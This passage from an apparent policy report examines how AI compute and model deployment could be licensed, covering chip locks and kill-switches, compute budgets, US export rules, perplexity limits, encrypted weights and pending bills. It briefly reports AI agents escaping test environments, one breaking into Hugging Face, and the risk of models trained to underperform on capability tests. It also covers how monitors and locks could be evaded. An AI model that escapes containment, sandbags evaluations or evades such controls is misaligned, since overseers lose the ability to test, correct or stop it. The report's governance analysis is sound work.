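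The idea goes back to a memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), which aimed for convincing prototypes by the end of 2025. The memo claimed that checks on the chip would remove the need for central chip registries, location tracking and human inspections. By April 2025, however, Petrie and colleagues expected that an international version would probably need a database of all powerful AI chips, to keep anyone from building a secret data centre with chips that lack the lock.

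Petrie and Aarne compare four ways to add FlexHEG functions to AI hardware. Building them into the chip gives the best security but takes longest. Firmware is quicker but relies on the chip's existing protection. Software on the host computer is easiest and can produce a credible record of past work, but it cannot prevent an owner from running different software. The fourth option is to retrofit an existing machine, for example by replacing the network card that connects it to the rest of the cluster. Data for large training runs has to pass through that card, and Amazon already fits its own cards in some Nvidia servers.

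The guarantee processor would ideally have about 1/192 of the computing power of a current Nvidia chip, enough to check one of the chip's 192 processing units by repeating its work. Petrie and Aarne guess that developers might tolerate a cost increase of 1% to 2% normally, and 5% if regulation required it. They also mention an existing prototype that monitors a chip through its power use, but it is far from the full design.

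Users would have to trust that the guarantee processor contains no hidden means of surveillance or control. Petrie and Aarne suggest publishing the design and comparing it with scans of randomly chosen chips. Another option is to install three processors from different manufacturers and act only when two agree. Ansari objects that a single processor, though easier to protect than thousands of scattered blocks, is also a single point of failure. Ansari also notes that nobody has published an estimate of how much passing all the chip's data through one processor would slow the chip.

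### A trigger from outside

*Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor* (Forzani, 2026), a Princeton senior thesis, describes the opposite of a licence: the GPU runs normally until a trusted monitor outside it sends a trigger. A small circuit then disables or slows the GPU. The trigger is a 64-byte encrypted message, which the circuit checks with a secret key stored on the chip. The circuit also uses a counter to reject old messages. It watches for triggers on the path to the GPU's memory, at a point invisible to both the operating system and the AI model.

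Forzani described the circuit in the detailed form that chip designers use before manufacture, and tested it with two simple GPU designs, TinyGPU and VortexGPU. The circuit accepted genuine triggers, rejected repeated ones and switched the restriction on and off correctly. Authentication took about 1,376 clock cycles, which is less than a microsecond on the hypothetical chip above. The circuit would occupy less than a millionth of a GPU's area, roughly the same share as one of Petrie's blocks.

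With this design, the GPU keeps running if the trigger does not arrive, a weakness that expiring licences avoid. Forzani experimented with hiding the trigger in ordinary-looking sentences that only a language model could decode. But the sentences were unusual enough for statistical tests to pick them out, and the decoding looked different from normal inference, so anyone trying to filter out triggers would know what to look for.

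Forzani's main concern was an AI model that might get around software safeguards. When the owner wants such a model stopped, a trigger that works in a microsecond is far better than a licence with a week left to run, but the licence is better against a defiant owner. A manufacturer could put both on the same chip.

In *The AI Kill Switch*, another Princeton thesis, Malek (2026) looked for the most effective part of a GPU to restrict. Simulations suggested shared memory, which the processing cores use for fast access to data. Malek designed a circuit that cuts off sections of this memory while the GPU is running. A licence lock could use the same method to slow a chip instead of halting it.

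### How well the locks would resist tampering

The person restrained by the lock usually has physical possession of the chip, and physical tampering is the main unsolved weakness of all these designs. CNAS distinguishes attackers who spend little and fear discovery, those who spend heavily but still want to keep the attack secret, and those who spend heavily and do not care who finds out.

Petrie concedes that the firmware lock is vulnerable to physical attack, but expects such attacks to need expensive equipment and to be hard to repeat reliably across thousands of chips. The embedded blocks are meant to withstand a stronger attack, in which a non-state group secretly spends a billion dollars trying to unlock at least 10,000 chips. Petrie treats resisting an open attack by a state as a more ambitious goal, and thinks outsiders would need to investigate the design and manufacturing closely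 before they could trust the result.

FlexHEG is meant to withstand attacks by states. If its enclosure detects an intrusion, it erases the chip's secret keys and can also disable the chip permanently. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some variant is feasible but accept that early versions may have to compromise on security. Petrie and Aarne found four devices sold by IBM and Private Machines that have the highest rating under a US government standard for protecting cryptographic hardware. Nobody has publicly broken any of the four, though it is unclear how well they would resist a state. An enclosure for AI chips would also have to let out much more heat than these devices do.

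Ansari argues that the locks can be useful without being unbreakable. For companies and well-funded private groups, breaking a lock only has to cost more than complying. If a state breaks one, inspectors have to be able to find evidence of it. States could attack individual chips, but he doubts they could attack thousands of them, and he worries more about sabotage during design or manufacture that would affect a whole production run.

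Evidence of tampering is enough to check how an owner used chips in the past, and it deters owners who fear being caught. It is much less effective at enforcing a licence, because an owner who openly breaks the lock can keep computing after inspectors find out. Petrie and Aarne require only tamper evidence for verifying past use, but want chips to disable themselves when tampered with if the aim is to guarantee future use. Self-disabling is the hardest part of the design, and an authoriser that expects open defiance needs it to work.

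### Readiness and replacement

Ansari based the April 2026 ratings on a review of published work and adopted the more cautious view where sources disagreed. "Near-term" means a mechanism needs engineering but no fundamental research. "Requires R&D" means it is plausible but has no working prototype.

| Mechanism | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|
| Legal licensing of large training runs, through reporting | Deployable now |
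| Licence checks built on existing commercial security features | Near-term |
| Licence checks that resist determined attackers | Requires R&D |
| Meters on the chip that count operations | Requires R&D |
| Off-switches built into the chip | Requires R&D |
| Remote disablement of chips | Requires R&D; politically speculative |

Ansari expects that many states would refuse to buy chips that a foreign government could turn off, and the political rating for remote disablement reflects this. Forzani's thesis, dated six days after Ansari's paper, barely changes the rating for off-switches, because it tested a different mechanism on far simpler GPUs.

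Even a finished design would take years to have much effect. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding new hardware to all the leading chip designs would take one to four years, and that older chips would remain useful for frontier training for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. If manufacturers started work in December 2026, the total of 3.7 to 7.9 years would end between the second half of 2030 and late 2034. Petrie and Aarne had wanted FlexHEG ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for the data centres that companies planned to build before 2030. Only a retrofit or a firmware version could now come close to meeting that schedule.

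Ansari gives 18 months to four years for development and another four years for the chips to spread, a total of five and a half to eight years. This only weakly confirms the other estimate, because Ansari took the figures from the CNAS report, which Aarne co-wrote.

Both estimates assume that new chips will provide far more computing power than the old ones. Petrie cites research that found the total computing power of Nvidia's chips was doubling every ten months. At that rate, the chips already in use when a locked generation went on sale would provide about 8% of the total computing power three years later. If growth slowed, the older chips would remain a significant share for longer.

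Old chips without a lock would also keep working. There might be too few of them to train a frontier model, but a handful can run one, so their owners could keep serving models without a licence long after every new chip had a lock. Only a firmware update could add a lock to the old chips, and that kind of lock is the easiest to break.

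## Licences that limit how much compute may run, and for whom

A graded licence lets a chip run but limits how much it may compute, how many other chips it may work with, which jobs it may do or whom it may serve. Anyone who wants to control the pace of AI needs this kind of licence, because a lock that can only turn a chip on or off treats a hospital's chatbot and a frontier training run alike. Some of these limits need new hardware, but others are ordinary legal conditions, such as the one the United States imposed on data centres around the world in November 2026.

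### Budgets of operations

A compute budget is the number of operations that a licence holder may use. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* calls a budget built into hardware a FLOP cap, after the floating-point operations that AI chips perform. It compares such controls to payroll tax, which an employer withholds before paying wages. A fine for exceeding a legal limit is more like a demand for back taxes, because officials can issue it only after they discover the breach.

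Setting the budget takes only arithmetic. At 40% utilisation, each chip in the example cluster performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, so a training run of 10^26 operations takes 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days. That is 289 days on 10,000 chips, or 29 days on 100,000. A licence for one million chip-days would rule out a run of this size however many chips the owner used, but it would still allow three runs of 10^25 operations each.

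The licence has to set its limit in operations, because a limit in days allows more compute on a larger cluster. The 10,000-chip cluster needs five weekly licences to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations, but a cluster of 100,000 chips passes it in under three days, on its first licence.

A budget works best against a single owner who trains one very large model by known methods on licensed chips. If the budget also counts inference, it could shut down a service that has trained nothing. The example cluster of 10,000 chips would perform about 1.3 × 10^26 operations if it served customers all year at the same 40% utilisation, which would exceed an annual budget of 10^26. The authoriser could exempt inference, but then someone would have to check that the exempt work is inference. Developers could also use the exempt compute to let a model reason for longer.

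As algorithms improve, a fixed compute budget allows more capable models. At the slowest rate Barnett cites, a threefold gain each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take fewer than 10^25 in a little over two years. At his fastest rate, the same reduction would take about seven months. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* suggests that an expert panel lower the limit whenever a model matches the previous best on a broad set of tests with less compute, and leave a wide safety margin because the tests are imprecise. Each reduction would subject smaller clusters, and so more owners, to the limit.

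An owner can also divide a run among several data centres. Twenty data centres with 5,000 chips each could finish a run of 10^26 operations in 29 days if they lost no efficiency from being far apart. Each would perform 5 × 10^24 operations, half the EU threshold. Scher and Thiergart also use a 5,000-chip site as their example of one that could join a covert distributed run, and they conclude that inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centres.

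### Caps on cluster size

A cap on cluster size limits how fast an owner can compute, but not for how long. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* cites one limit from regulatory proposals of 10^20 operations a second. This is a loose limit, equal to 100,000 of the chips above at full speed. The times below again assume that each chip is 40% busy.

| Chips working together | Time to 10^25 operations | Time to 10^26 operations |
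|---|---|---|
| 128 | 6.2 years | 62 years |
| 10,000 | 29 days | 289 days |
| 100,000 | 2.9 days | 29 days |

The smallest group in the table comes from Scher and Thiergart, who describe sets of 128 chips with fast connections inside each set and very slow connections to everything outside it. A chatbot's answers are short text that a slow connection can carry easily. Chips training a model together must keep exchanging gradients (the corrections each training step makes to the model's weights), which are far larger than those answers. The owner could therefore still serve customers with the whole fleet but could not efficiently train a frontier model on it. Inspectors would need to visit and monitor the site but would not need to see any code.

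This looks like the least disruptive limit, because it doesn't affect most paying customers. But it works only if training continues to need fast connections, and researchers keep finding ways to train with less communication. Reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for successful attempts at a task, is also largely text generation, so developers could do some of it inside the small groups.

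### Approval of single workloads

Under workload approval, a developer describes a planned job and the authoriser licenses only that job. Petrie and colleagues suggest that chips with their guarantee processor could require the consent of several states for a large training run. The chips could also make training conditional on regular tests and stop it if the model passed a capability limit, or block especially risky kinds of model beyond a low amount of compute. The tests are the weak part because a developer could train a model to do badly on them, and Petrie and colleagues accept that detecting this without exposing the developer's secrets is very difficult.

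Without special hardware, inspectors would have to rely on what Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting. The data centre logs every job, and a verifier re-runs a sample to check that the log is accurate. The owner then shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run.

The lower the limit on the size of a run, the more of the cluster's work its owner must explain. The 10,000-chip cluster supplies 87.6 million chip-hours a year. A run of 10^26 operations needs about 69 million, so the owner can rule one out by accounting for a little over a fifth of the year's work. A run of 10^25 needs only about 7 million, so the owner would have to account for roughly 92%. Even then, ten owners of such clusters who each left 8% unexplained would together have enough chip-hours for a run of 10^26.

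Re-running jobs also requires a data centre that both sides trust with the developer's code and data, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order" between rival states. Inspectors could try to classify jobs from outside, for example by power use, but a state that wanted to disguise a training run would probably find a way.

### Cloud providers as enforcers

A cloud provider already knows who rents its chips, how many and for how long, and it can cut a customer off. A government that can put pressure on the provider can therefore limit AI compute by customer without changing the chips.

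The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a US export rule, requires a licence to ship advanced chips to some data centres outside the United States. Since 19 November 2026, a seller has needed one if it knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, a significant volume of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Officials review applications case by case.

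"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the bureau's measure of chip power. That is about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At the speed assumed above, which is close to an H100's, 750 chips would take more than ten years to complete a run of 10^26 operations and just over a year for 10^25. The threshold is therefore far below the scale of frontier training, and the rule will also cover sizeable inference services. The bureau adds linked data centres together, so a company cannot stay under the threshold by spreading its customers over several sites that share work.

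This licence is tied to use because it also covers chips that have already arrived. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a data centre that bought chips for permitted customers needs a new licence before it starts serving Chinese companies above the threshold, even if it had no part in the original export. Operators that were already serving such companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". No mechanism in the chips enforces the rule, so an operator in Malaysia that ignores it can keep its present chips running, but it may not be able to buy the next generation.

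The rule also exempts computing power used for commercial recommender systems, which rank products or posts for shoppers and social media users, if the exporter reports the arrangement. These systems may run on the same chips as language models, so the exemption depends on the operator knowing what its customer uses the chips for and reporting it truthfully.

WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes how the bureau tries to make data centre operators collect information about their customers. If a data centre will not or cannot provide enough of this information, the bureau presumes that the exporter knows of a violation. Indirect access also counts, so an operator may have to learn about its customers' customers.

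Courts may not uphold the whole rule. The bureau used to advise that export law did not cover renting out computing power, because the provider ships nothing to the user. It also supported a bill to extend its authority, but Congress has not passed it. WilmerHale considers it unclear whether existing law supports every part of the rule.

Other US limits have been set by quantity. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have given most countries outside a group of close allies a default allocation of 790 million units each, according to Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025). By the same conversion, that is about 49,000 H100s. The government never enforced the rule, and the November rule formally repealed it. Under the January 2026 rules, exporters selling H200 chips to China must show that the computing power they send does not exceed half of what they ship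 to American customers, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. This ceiling limits China's share but lets the total grow as fast as American demand.

Manufacturers can also set conditions. According to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*, Nvidia told data centre operators in early November that 51% of their business had to come from non-Chinese companies. An operator with 100,000 chips could have rented nearly half of them to Chinese companies under Nvidia's condition, but the government's rule requires a licence to rent them more than about 750.

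### The case for controlled scaling

The US rule decides who may use compute. Supporters of controlled scaling want to decide how much anyone may use, and to release more only as safety work catches up. Their argument needs four premises:

1. The risk from AI grows with the compute used to build it.
2. Officials can count that compute.
3. They can refuse more of it before a dangerous model exists.
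4. A refusal stops the activity and does not merely move it.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* supports the link between compute and risk by citing the past fourteen years, in which the compute used to train leading models grew 1.5 billion times and their abilities grew with it. But algorithms also improved, which complicates this argument. A commentator quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, argues that much of the recent acceleration in AI research seems to come from using compute more efficiently rather than using more of it. Sastry and colleagues argue that the most capable model of the day still tends to need the biggest clusters, but this doesn't address a danger that appears at a fixed level of ability.

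Counting compute is easiest when owners cooperate. Scher and Thiergart assumed strong political support for an agreement, but still judged it difficult to verify that no one was conducting a large training run, mainly because training can be distributed and jobs are easy to disguise. They are more hopeful about access, because on-site inspectors can often make up for missing technology, and interviews and whistleblowers can reveal what a chip count misses. This seems right for a few large, known data centres, but if a government refuses to admit inspectors, other governments must rely on estimates.

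Developers often learn what a model can do only after they have built it, so an authoriser might approve every stage of a run and discover the danger at the end. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* argues that a limit on computing operations would halt the run even if nobody had recognised the danger, which tests can miss. However, the limit also halts harmless runs, and the authoriser has no direct evidence about where to set it. Halting during development is possible. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026 to work on safety and security, at what it called a "real competitive cost". An outside authoriser would usually know less about a model than OpenAI knew about its own.

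The history of US chip controls weakens the claim that refusing permission stops the activity. After the United States barred Chinese companies from buying the best chips, they rented them abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers as demand in China fell. An October 2023 rule barred exports to third countries "for an entity" based in China but did not expressly mention rented computing power. Express mention came three years later, in the November 2026 rule.

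Only a limit that covers all customers can slow scaling as a whole, because a limit on particular customers just changes who scales. Moving may be slow and costly for those customers, and a government that controls the supply of chips may be able to follow them, as the United States is now trying to do. But even if the new US rule works perfectly, the owners of the chips in Malaysia can rent them to someone else.

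The argument for limiting compute through licences is reasonably strong when the aim is to delay the largest training runs by a few years, provided the developers all depend on the same supply of chips and their governments agree to inspections. It is weak when the aim is to keep a known capability out of reach permanently, or when a single country acts alone.

### The reserve of idle chips

If an authoriser limits how many chips may run while factories keep making them, unused chips accumulate. If it registers 100,000 chips and activates 10,000, a run of 10^26 operations takes 289 days on the active chips. Anyone who activates the other 90,000 can cut this to 29 days, without a new factory, power station or shipment if the chips are already installed.

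The reserve of unused chips also becomes more powerful as algorithms improve, so a limit meant to make progress gradual could allow a sudden jump later. If algorithms improve threefold a year, then after two years the same result takes a ninth of the operations, and all 100,000 chips together could produce it in about three days.

Several kinds of people might release the idle compute. A new government could inherit the authoriser's signing keys and decide to race. An official could misuse the keys, or a thief could steal them. Someone might also find a flaw in the lock that lets them unlock every chip of the same design. Idle chips that are powered and connected could start work as soon as they received their licences, so a military draft is a poor guide to how quickly this could happen. The US draft agency had 193 days to deliver its first conscripts.

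Few companies will buy chips that they may never be allowed to use, so a large reserve of idle chips is most likely to form when an authoriser suddenly tightens limits on chips that companies already own. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips lose their value for frontier training within about four years, which also limits the risk from a reserve. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* includes production quotas among its measures. These would keep the reserve from forming at all, but they are slow to reverse if the authoriser later decides that more compute is safe.

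Another approach is to make the reserve slow to use. Owners could store the network equipment away from the idle chips, or wire the chips only in small groups, so that preparing them for a large training run would take weeks of visible work. Officials could also agree in advance to release only a few per cent of the reserve each month, with separate approval for each release. This schedule would restrain an impatient official but not someone who has broken the lock, while the missing network connections would slow down both.

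Chips in use can also serve as a reserve for training. An owner licensed only to run inference for customers could break the terms and switch its chips to training, and most of the world's AI compute is used for inference. An authoriser that counted only idle chips would underestimate how much training could begin at short notice.

### Limiting capability instead of compute

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman propose limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Limiting capability directly would avoid using compute as a proxy for it. The limits would rise as safety methods and human abilities improved, and developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. The criteria for passing the first would focus on whether people can still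 monitor what the models are doing.

The proposed measure is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, had argued for it eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Given a passage, a model assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The higher the probability it gives to the tokens that follow, the lower its perplexity. OpenAI publishes the logarithm of perplexity, measured on code from its internal collection that it keeps out of training.

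Small changes in a model's log-perplexity can apparently accompany large changes in its ability. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. At about 0.76, a later model began solving open mathematics problems that OpenAI had been setting its models. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability given to the correct token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the later model, and would be about 50% in the range where OpenAI expects those abilities.

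A perplexity limit addresses the main weakness of a compute budget, which is that more efficient algorithms let developers train more capable models with the same compute. If a developer finds an algorithm that reaches the same score with a tenth of the operations, the limit on the score stays the same. Developers can also measure the score repeatedly during training and stop as they approach the limit.

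Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity misses some gains. For example, letting a model reason step by step greatly increases its abilities without lowering its perplexity. Developers also use different test data, which makes their scores hard to compare, and nobody knows the lowest possible score. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Pachocki set neither a first limit nor a date.

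A limit on perplexity could also change how developers work. If better text prediction counts against them and reinforcement learning doesn't, they will probably put more effort into reinforcement learning, and models could become more capable while their scores stay the same. Developers might also game the test by making their models look worse, for example by leaving out training data that resembles the test.

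The OpenAI proposal also does not specify who would verify the scores or what would happen to a company that crossed a limit, as Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out. Outsiders cannot check scores that come from OpenAI's private code. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the rival developer Anthropic, has welcomed perplexity as a step towards a common measure of capability, but he wants a law under which public agencies or licensed testers could block a model's training or deployment.

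A chip can count operations far more easily than it can measure a model's ability, and an inspector can count chips without seeing the model. Compute limits and capability limits could therefore work together. The authoriser would use capability tests, including perplexity, to decide when to lower the compute budget, and chips, cloud providers and inspectors would enforce that budget.

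## Permission to put a model into service

Limits on compute affect what developers can build, but someone must still decide who may run a finished model and for what purpose. Activating a model means granting that permission, and developers usually grant it in stages. Their own staff use the model first, for coding, research or producing training data. A limited release then gives access to selected outsiders. A general release opens the model to anyone who pays, or to everyone if the developer publishes the weights.

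An authoriser could require a licence at any of these stages. If the law does not require one until general release, officials may never see some of the most capable models.

### Models that stay inside the company

In August 2026 Anthropic described an unreleased model called Model 2. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026), the company had no plans to release it, but staff were using it "heavily", along with a model called Mythos 5, for coding, data generation and long autonomous tasks. A model used this way helps to build its successor even though it has no customers. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks* reports that by May, Anthropic's Claude models were writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase.

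In November, more than two dozen people familiar with internal discussions at Anthropic and OpenAI spoke to Axios. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* reports that many employees doubted the companies could safely release their strongest models, and that staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Some wanted to stop training new ones. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* adds that the models had become difficult or even impossible to control in some tests. OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said it might hold models back even if doing so hurt the company, and that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

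The employees are anonymous, so it is hard to tell how many of their colleagues agree. But Anthropic concedes in its reply the point that matters for licensing. Under a law that applied only at public release, a company could keep a dangerous model in-house and use it to develop the next one without breaking any rule. A demanding review might encourage this, because the company could avoid the review by not selling the model.

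Even a licence for internal use would come too late to prevent some accidents. In July OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the breach began during an internal test of hacking ability and involved an unreleased model. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta have also seen models escape their test environments. Officials can't require a model to pass its tests before anyone runs it, since testing a model means running it. They could instead set conditions for the test, such as no internet connection and a person watching who can stop it.

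In September, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation and other organisations asked the Senate for more examination of models before companies deploy them, "both internally and externally" (ARI, 2026).

### Gates that developers built themselves

Some developers already restrict access to their most capable models. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, but gave only a handful of organisations access because it was worried about the model's hacking ability. These included the partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for providing the model to defenders of important software.

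In June Anthropic launched two products based on a single newer model, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*. Claude Fable 5, the public version, had safeguards that sent certain requests to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model that could not complete the most dangerous ones. These requests concerned hacking, biology, chemistry or copying the newer model's abilities. Anthropic accepted that the safeguards would at first also redirect some legitimate scientific and security work. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, in collaboration with the US government.

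OpenAI made a similar choice in September. It said its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of hacking ability and that it would release the model broadly but at first offer its strongest hacking abilities only to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

Tiers of access make it harder to define what a model licence covers. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, so a licence for the weights alone would cover both. The authoriser would have to license each combination of weights, safeguards and users, and decide which changes need a new application. For example, if Anthropic relaxed a filter that sent too many biologists to Opus 4.8, the risk might change without any change to the weights.

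Such gates also leave the judgement to the developer. When Anthropic previewed Mythos, it considered no existing safeguards sufficient for wider access. Less than three months later, it released Fable 5 after running its own safety tests and after attacks by outside testers. The new safeguards may have justified the change, but no law required Anthropic to get outside approval.

### Weights that stay encrypted

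A developer can enforce access limits on its own servers. If the model runs on somebody else's hardware, encryption can enforce part of the permission. The owner of the hardware receives the weights as an encrypted file, which is useless without a key, and a key server decides which machines get one:

1. The machine sets aside a protected area that the rest of its software cannot read, and loads the program that will run the model.
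2. The hardware signs a report identifying itself and that program, using a secret key from the factory. Engineers call this attestation.
3. The key server checks the signature and compares the report with a list of approved hardware and software. It can also check that the model still has a licence.
4. If everything matches, the server sends the decryption key in a form that only the protected area can read. The machine decrypts the weights there and starts work.

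The key server can refuse the next request, but a machine that already has the key may keep running until it restarts. The approved program can limit this by deleting the key after, say, seven days and requesting it again. This works like an expiring chip licence, except that it applies to one model. If the authoriser withholds the key to a dangerous model, the same chips can still run other models, such as a hospital's chatbot.

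*Etching AI Controls Into Silicon Could Keep Doomsday at Bay* (Knight, 2024) describes an early version, which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, and the start-up Mithril Security demonstrated in November 2023. They used the security module of an Intel processor to restrict unauthorised use of an AI model. Tim Fist, who co-wrote the CNAS report on chip licences, told Knight that a protocol could also make deployment depend on a minimum score in a safety evaluation. In the scheme above, the key server would check for a signed test result before sending the key.

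The demonstration used an ordinary processor, but frontier models run on GPUs. Nvidia's H100 and later data centre chips have a confidential computing mode that supports attestation and encrypts data on its way to the GPU, and cloud companies rent out machines with it. The basic parts are therefore available, but customers mostly use them to hide their data or models from the cloud company. They hold the keys themselves, so giving a regulator control of the keys would be a new use.

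The main weakness is that the developer has an unencrypted copy of the weights, which it can run without a key from the key server, unless the model was also trained inside protected hardware that someone else controls. Encryption can restrain a customer or a foreign data centre, but it does little to restrict the developer's own use. As with the chip locks, a customer with physical possession of the machine might also break its protection, and would need to succeed only once to get a permanent copy of the weights.

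### A voluntary review that became hard to refuse

At the start of 2026, the US government had no formal process for checking new AI models before release. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), that created a voluntary one. It directed agencies to develop classified tests of models' hacking ability within 60 days. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would then decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".

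A developer that took part could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom the government would help to select. The review therefore came earlier than one tied to public launch. It did not apply to internal use, and the tests covered only hacking. The order also ruled out reading this section of its text as authority for "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

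A May draft allowed up to 90 days for the review, but some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

In practice the review soon became difficult to refuse. Ten days after the order was signed, the government used export controls to force Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. On 26 June OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. It said publicly that officials had asked for this. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that these steps, together with a framework that officials completed in August but did not publish, amount to licensing without a statute.

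The Center often criticises the administration, and its claim that OpenAI acted out of fear is an inference. OpenAI's own statement is stronger evidence. China's filing system is in effect a licence because companies must wait and officials can refuse them. The text of the June order included neither feature, but the launch of GPT-5.6 came close to having both. OpenAI waited 12 days between the limited launch and the reported approval, and it had just seen what could happen to a company the government wanted to stop.

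OpenAI and Anthropic objected to case-by-case decisions and asked the administration to set up a regular process, according to Axios' *Scoop*. OpenAI complained that such reviews keep the best tools from users, including people who defend computer systems.

### The bills in Congress

Proposals to license frontier models predate this dispute. OpenAI openly advocated licensing in 2023 (CSIS, *Toward a Federal Framework*). A 2025 Senate bill would have kept advanced systems off the market until they met safety criteria in a programme run by the Department of Energy (Nextgov, *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market*, 2025). In September 2026, Senate negotiators were drafting another bill that would have let the federal government block unsafe models but would also have overridden state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe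 models*, 2026).

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals as of early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| | MONITOR Act | Revised FRONTIER Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Senator Adam Schiff | Representative Lori Trahan | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
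| Who evaluates models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Condition for release | Prior government approval | No binding federal safety standards, but the government can block a dangerous model | Government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block release |
| Testing before internal use | Not a central feature | Not a central feature | Yes |
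| Power to limit the growth of capability | No | No | Yes |

The MONITOR Act is a licensing law in the ordinary sense. Hashim and colleagues describe it as formalising what the Trump administration was already doing.

The FRONTIER Act began in July as a bipartisan bill covering developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. A new Commerce Department official would license and oversee independent verifiers (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Frontier Act Section by Section*, 2026). The July text defines catastrophic risk as a material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *The Frontier Act*, 2026). The definition covers developing, storing and using a model as well as deploying it, so it would still apply to a model kept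 in-house. According to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), Trahan's November revision adds catastrophic risk from recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops more capable AI.

The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, but it comes closest to covering all the stages of a model's use. Evaluators would test models before companies deployed them internally or externally. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, could also require developers to stay within limits on how fast capabilities grow, or on "inputs to the development of frontier models". Inputs would presumably include compute, so the draft could provide a legal basis for the compute budgets described earlier. CAISI could also require meaningful human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

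Most of the draft's measures would take effect 18 months after it passed, so if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would begin in July 2028. The Commerce Secretary's emergency powers would start almost immediately. Democrats take control of Congress in January, but AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) predicts that the draft will be hard to pass, partly because Trump dislikes anything that might slow the industry.

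Licensing the company is an alternative to licensing each model. Under a framework from Representative Pramila Jayapal, AI companies would need a federal charter, as national banks do, and would have to renew it every ten years. Congress would have to approve the charters of companies worth $1 billion or more, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). The charter requirement would apply whether or not a company sold its models. High-risk systems would still need separate approval before release.

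### Can evaluators recognise a dangerous model?

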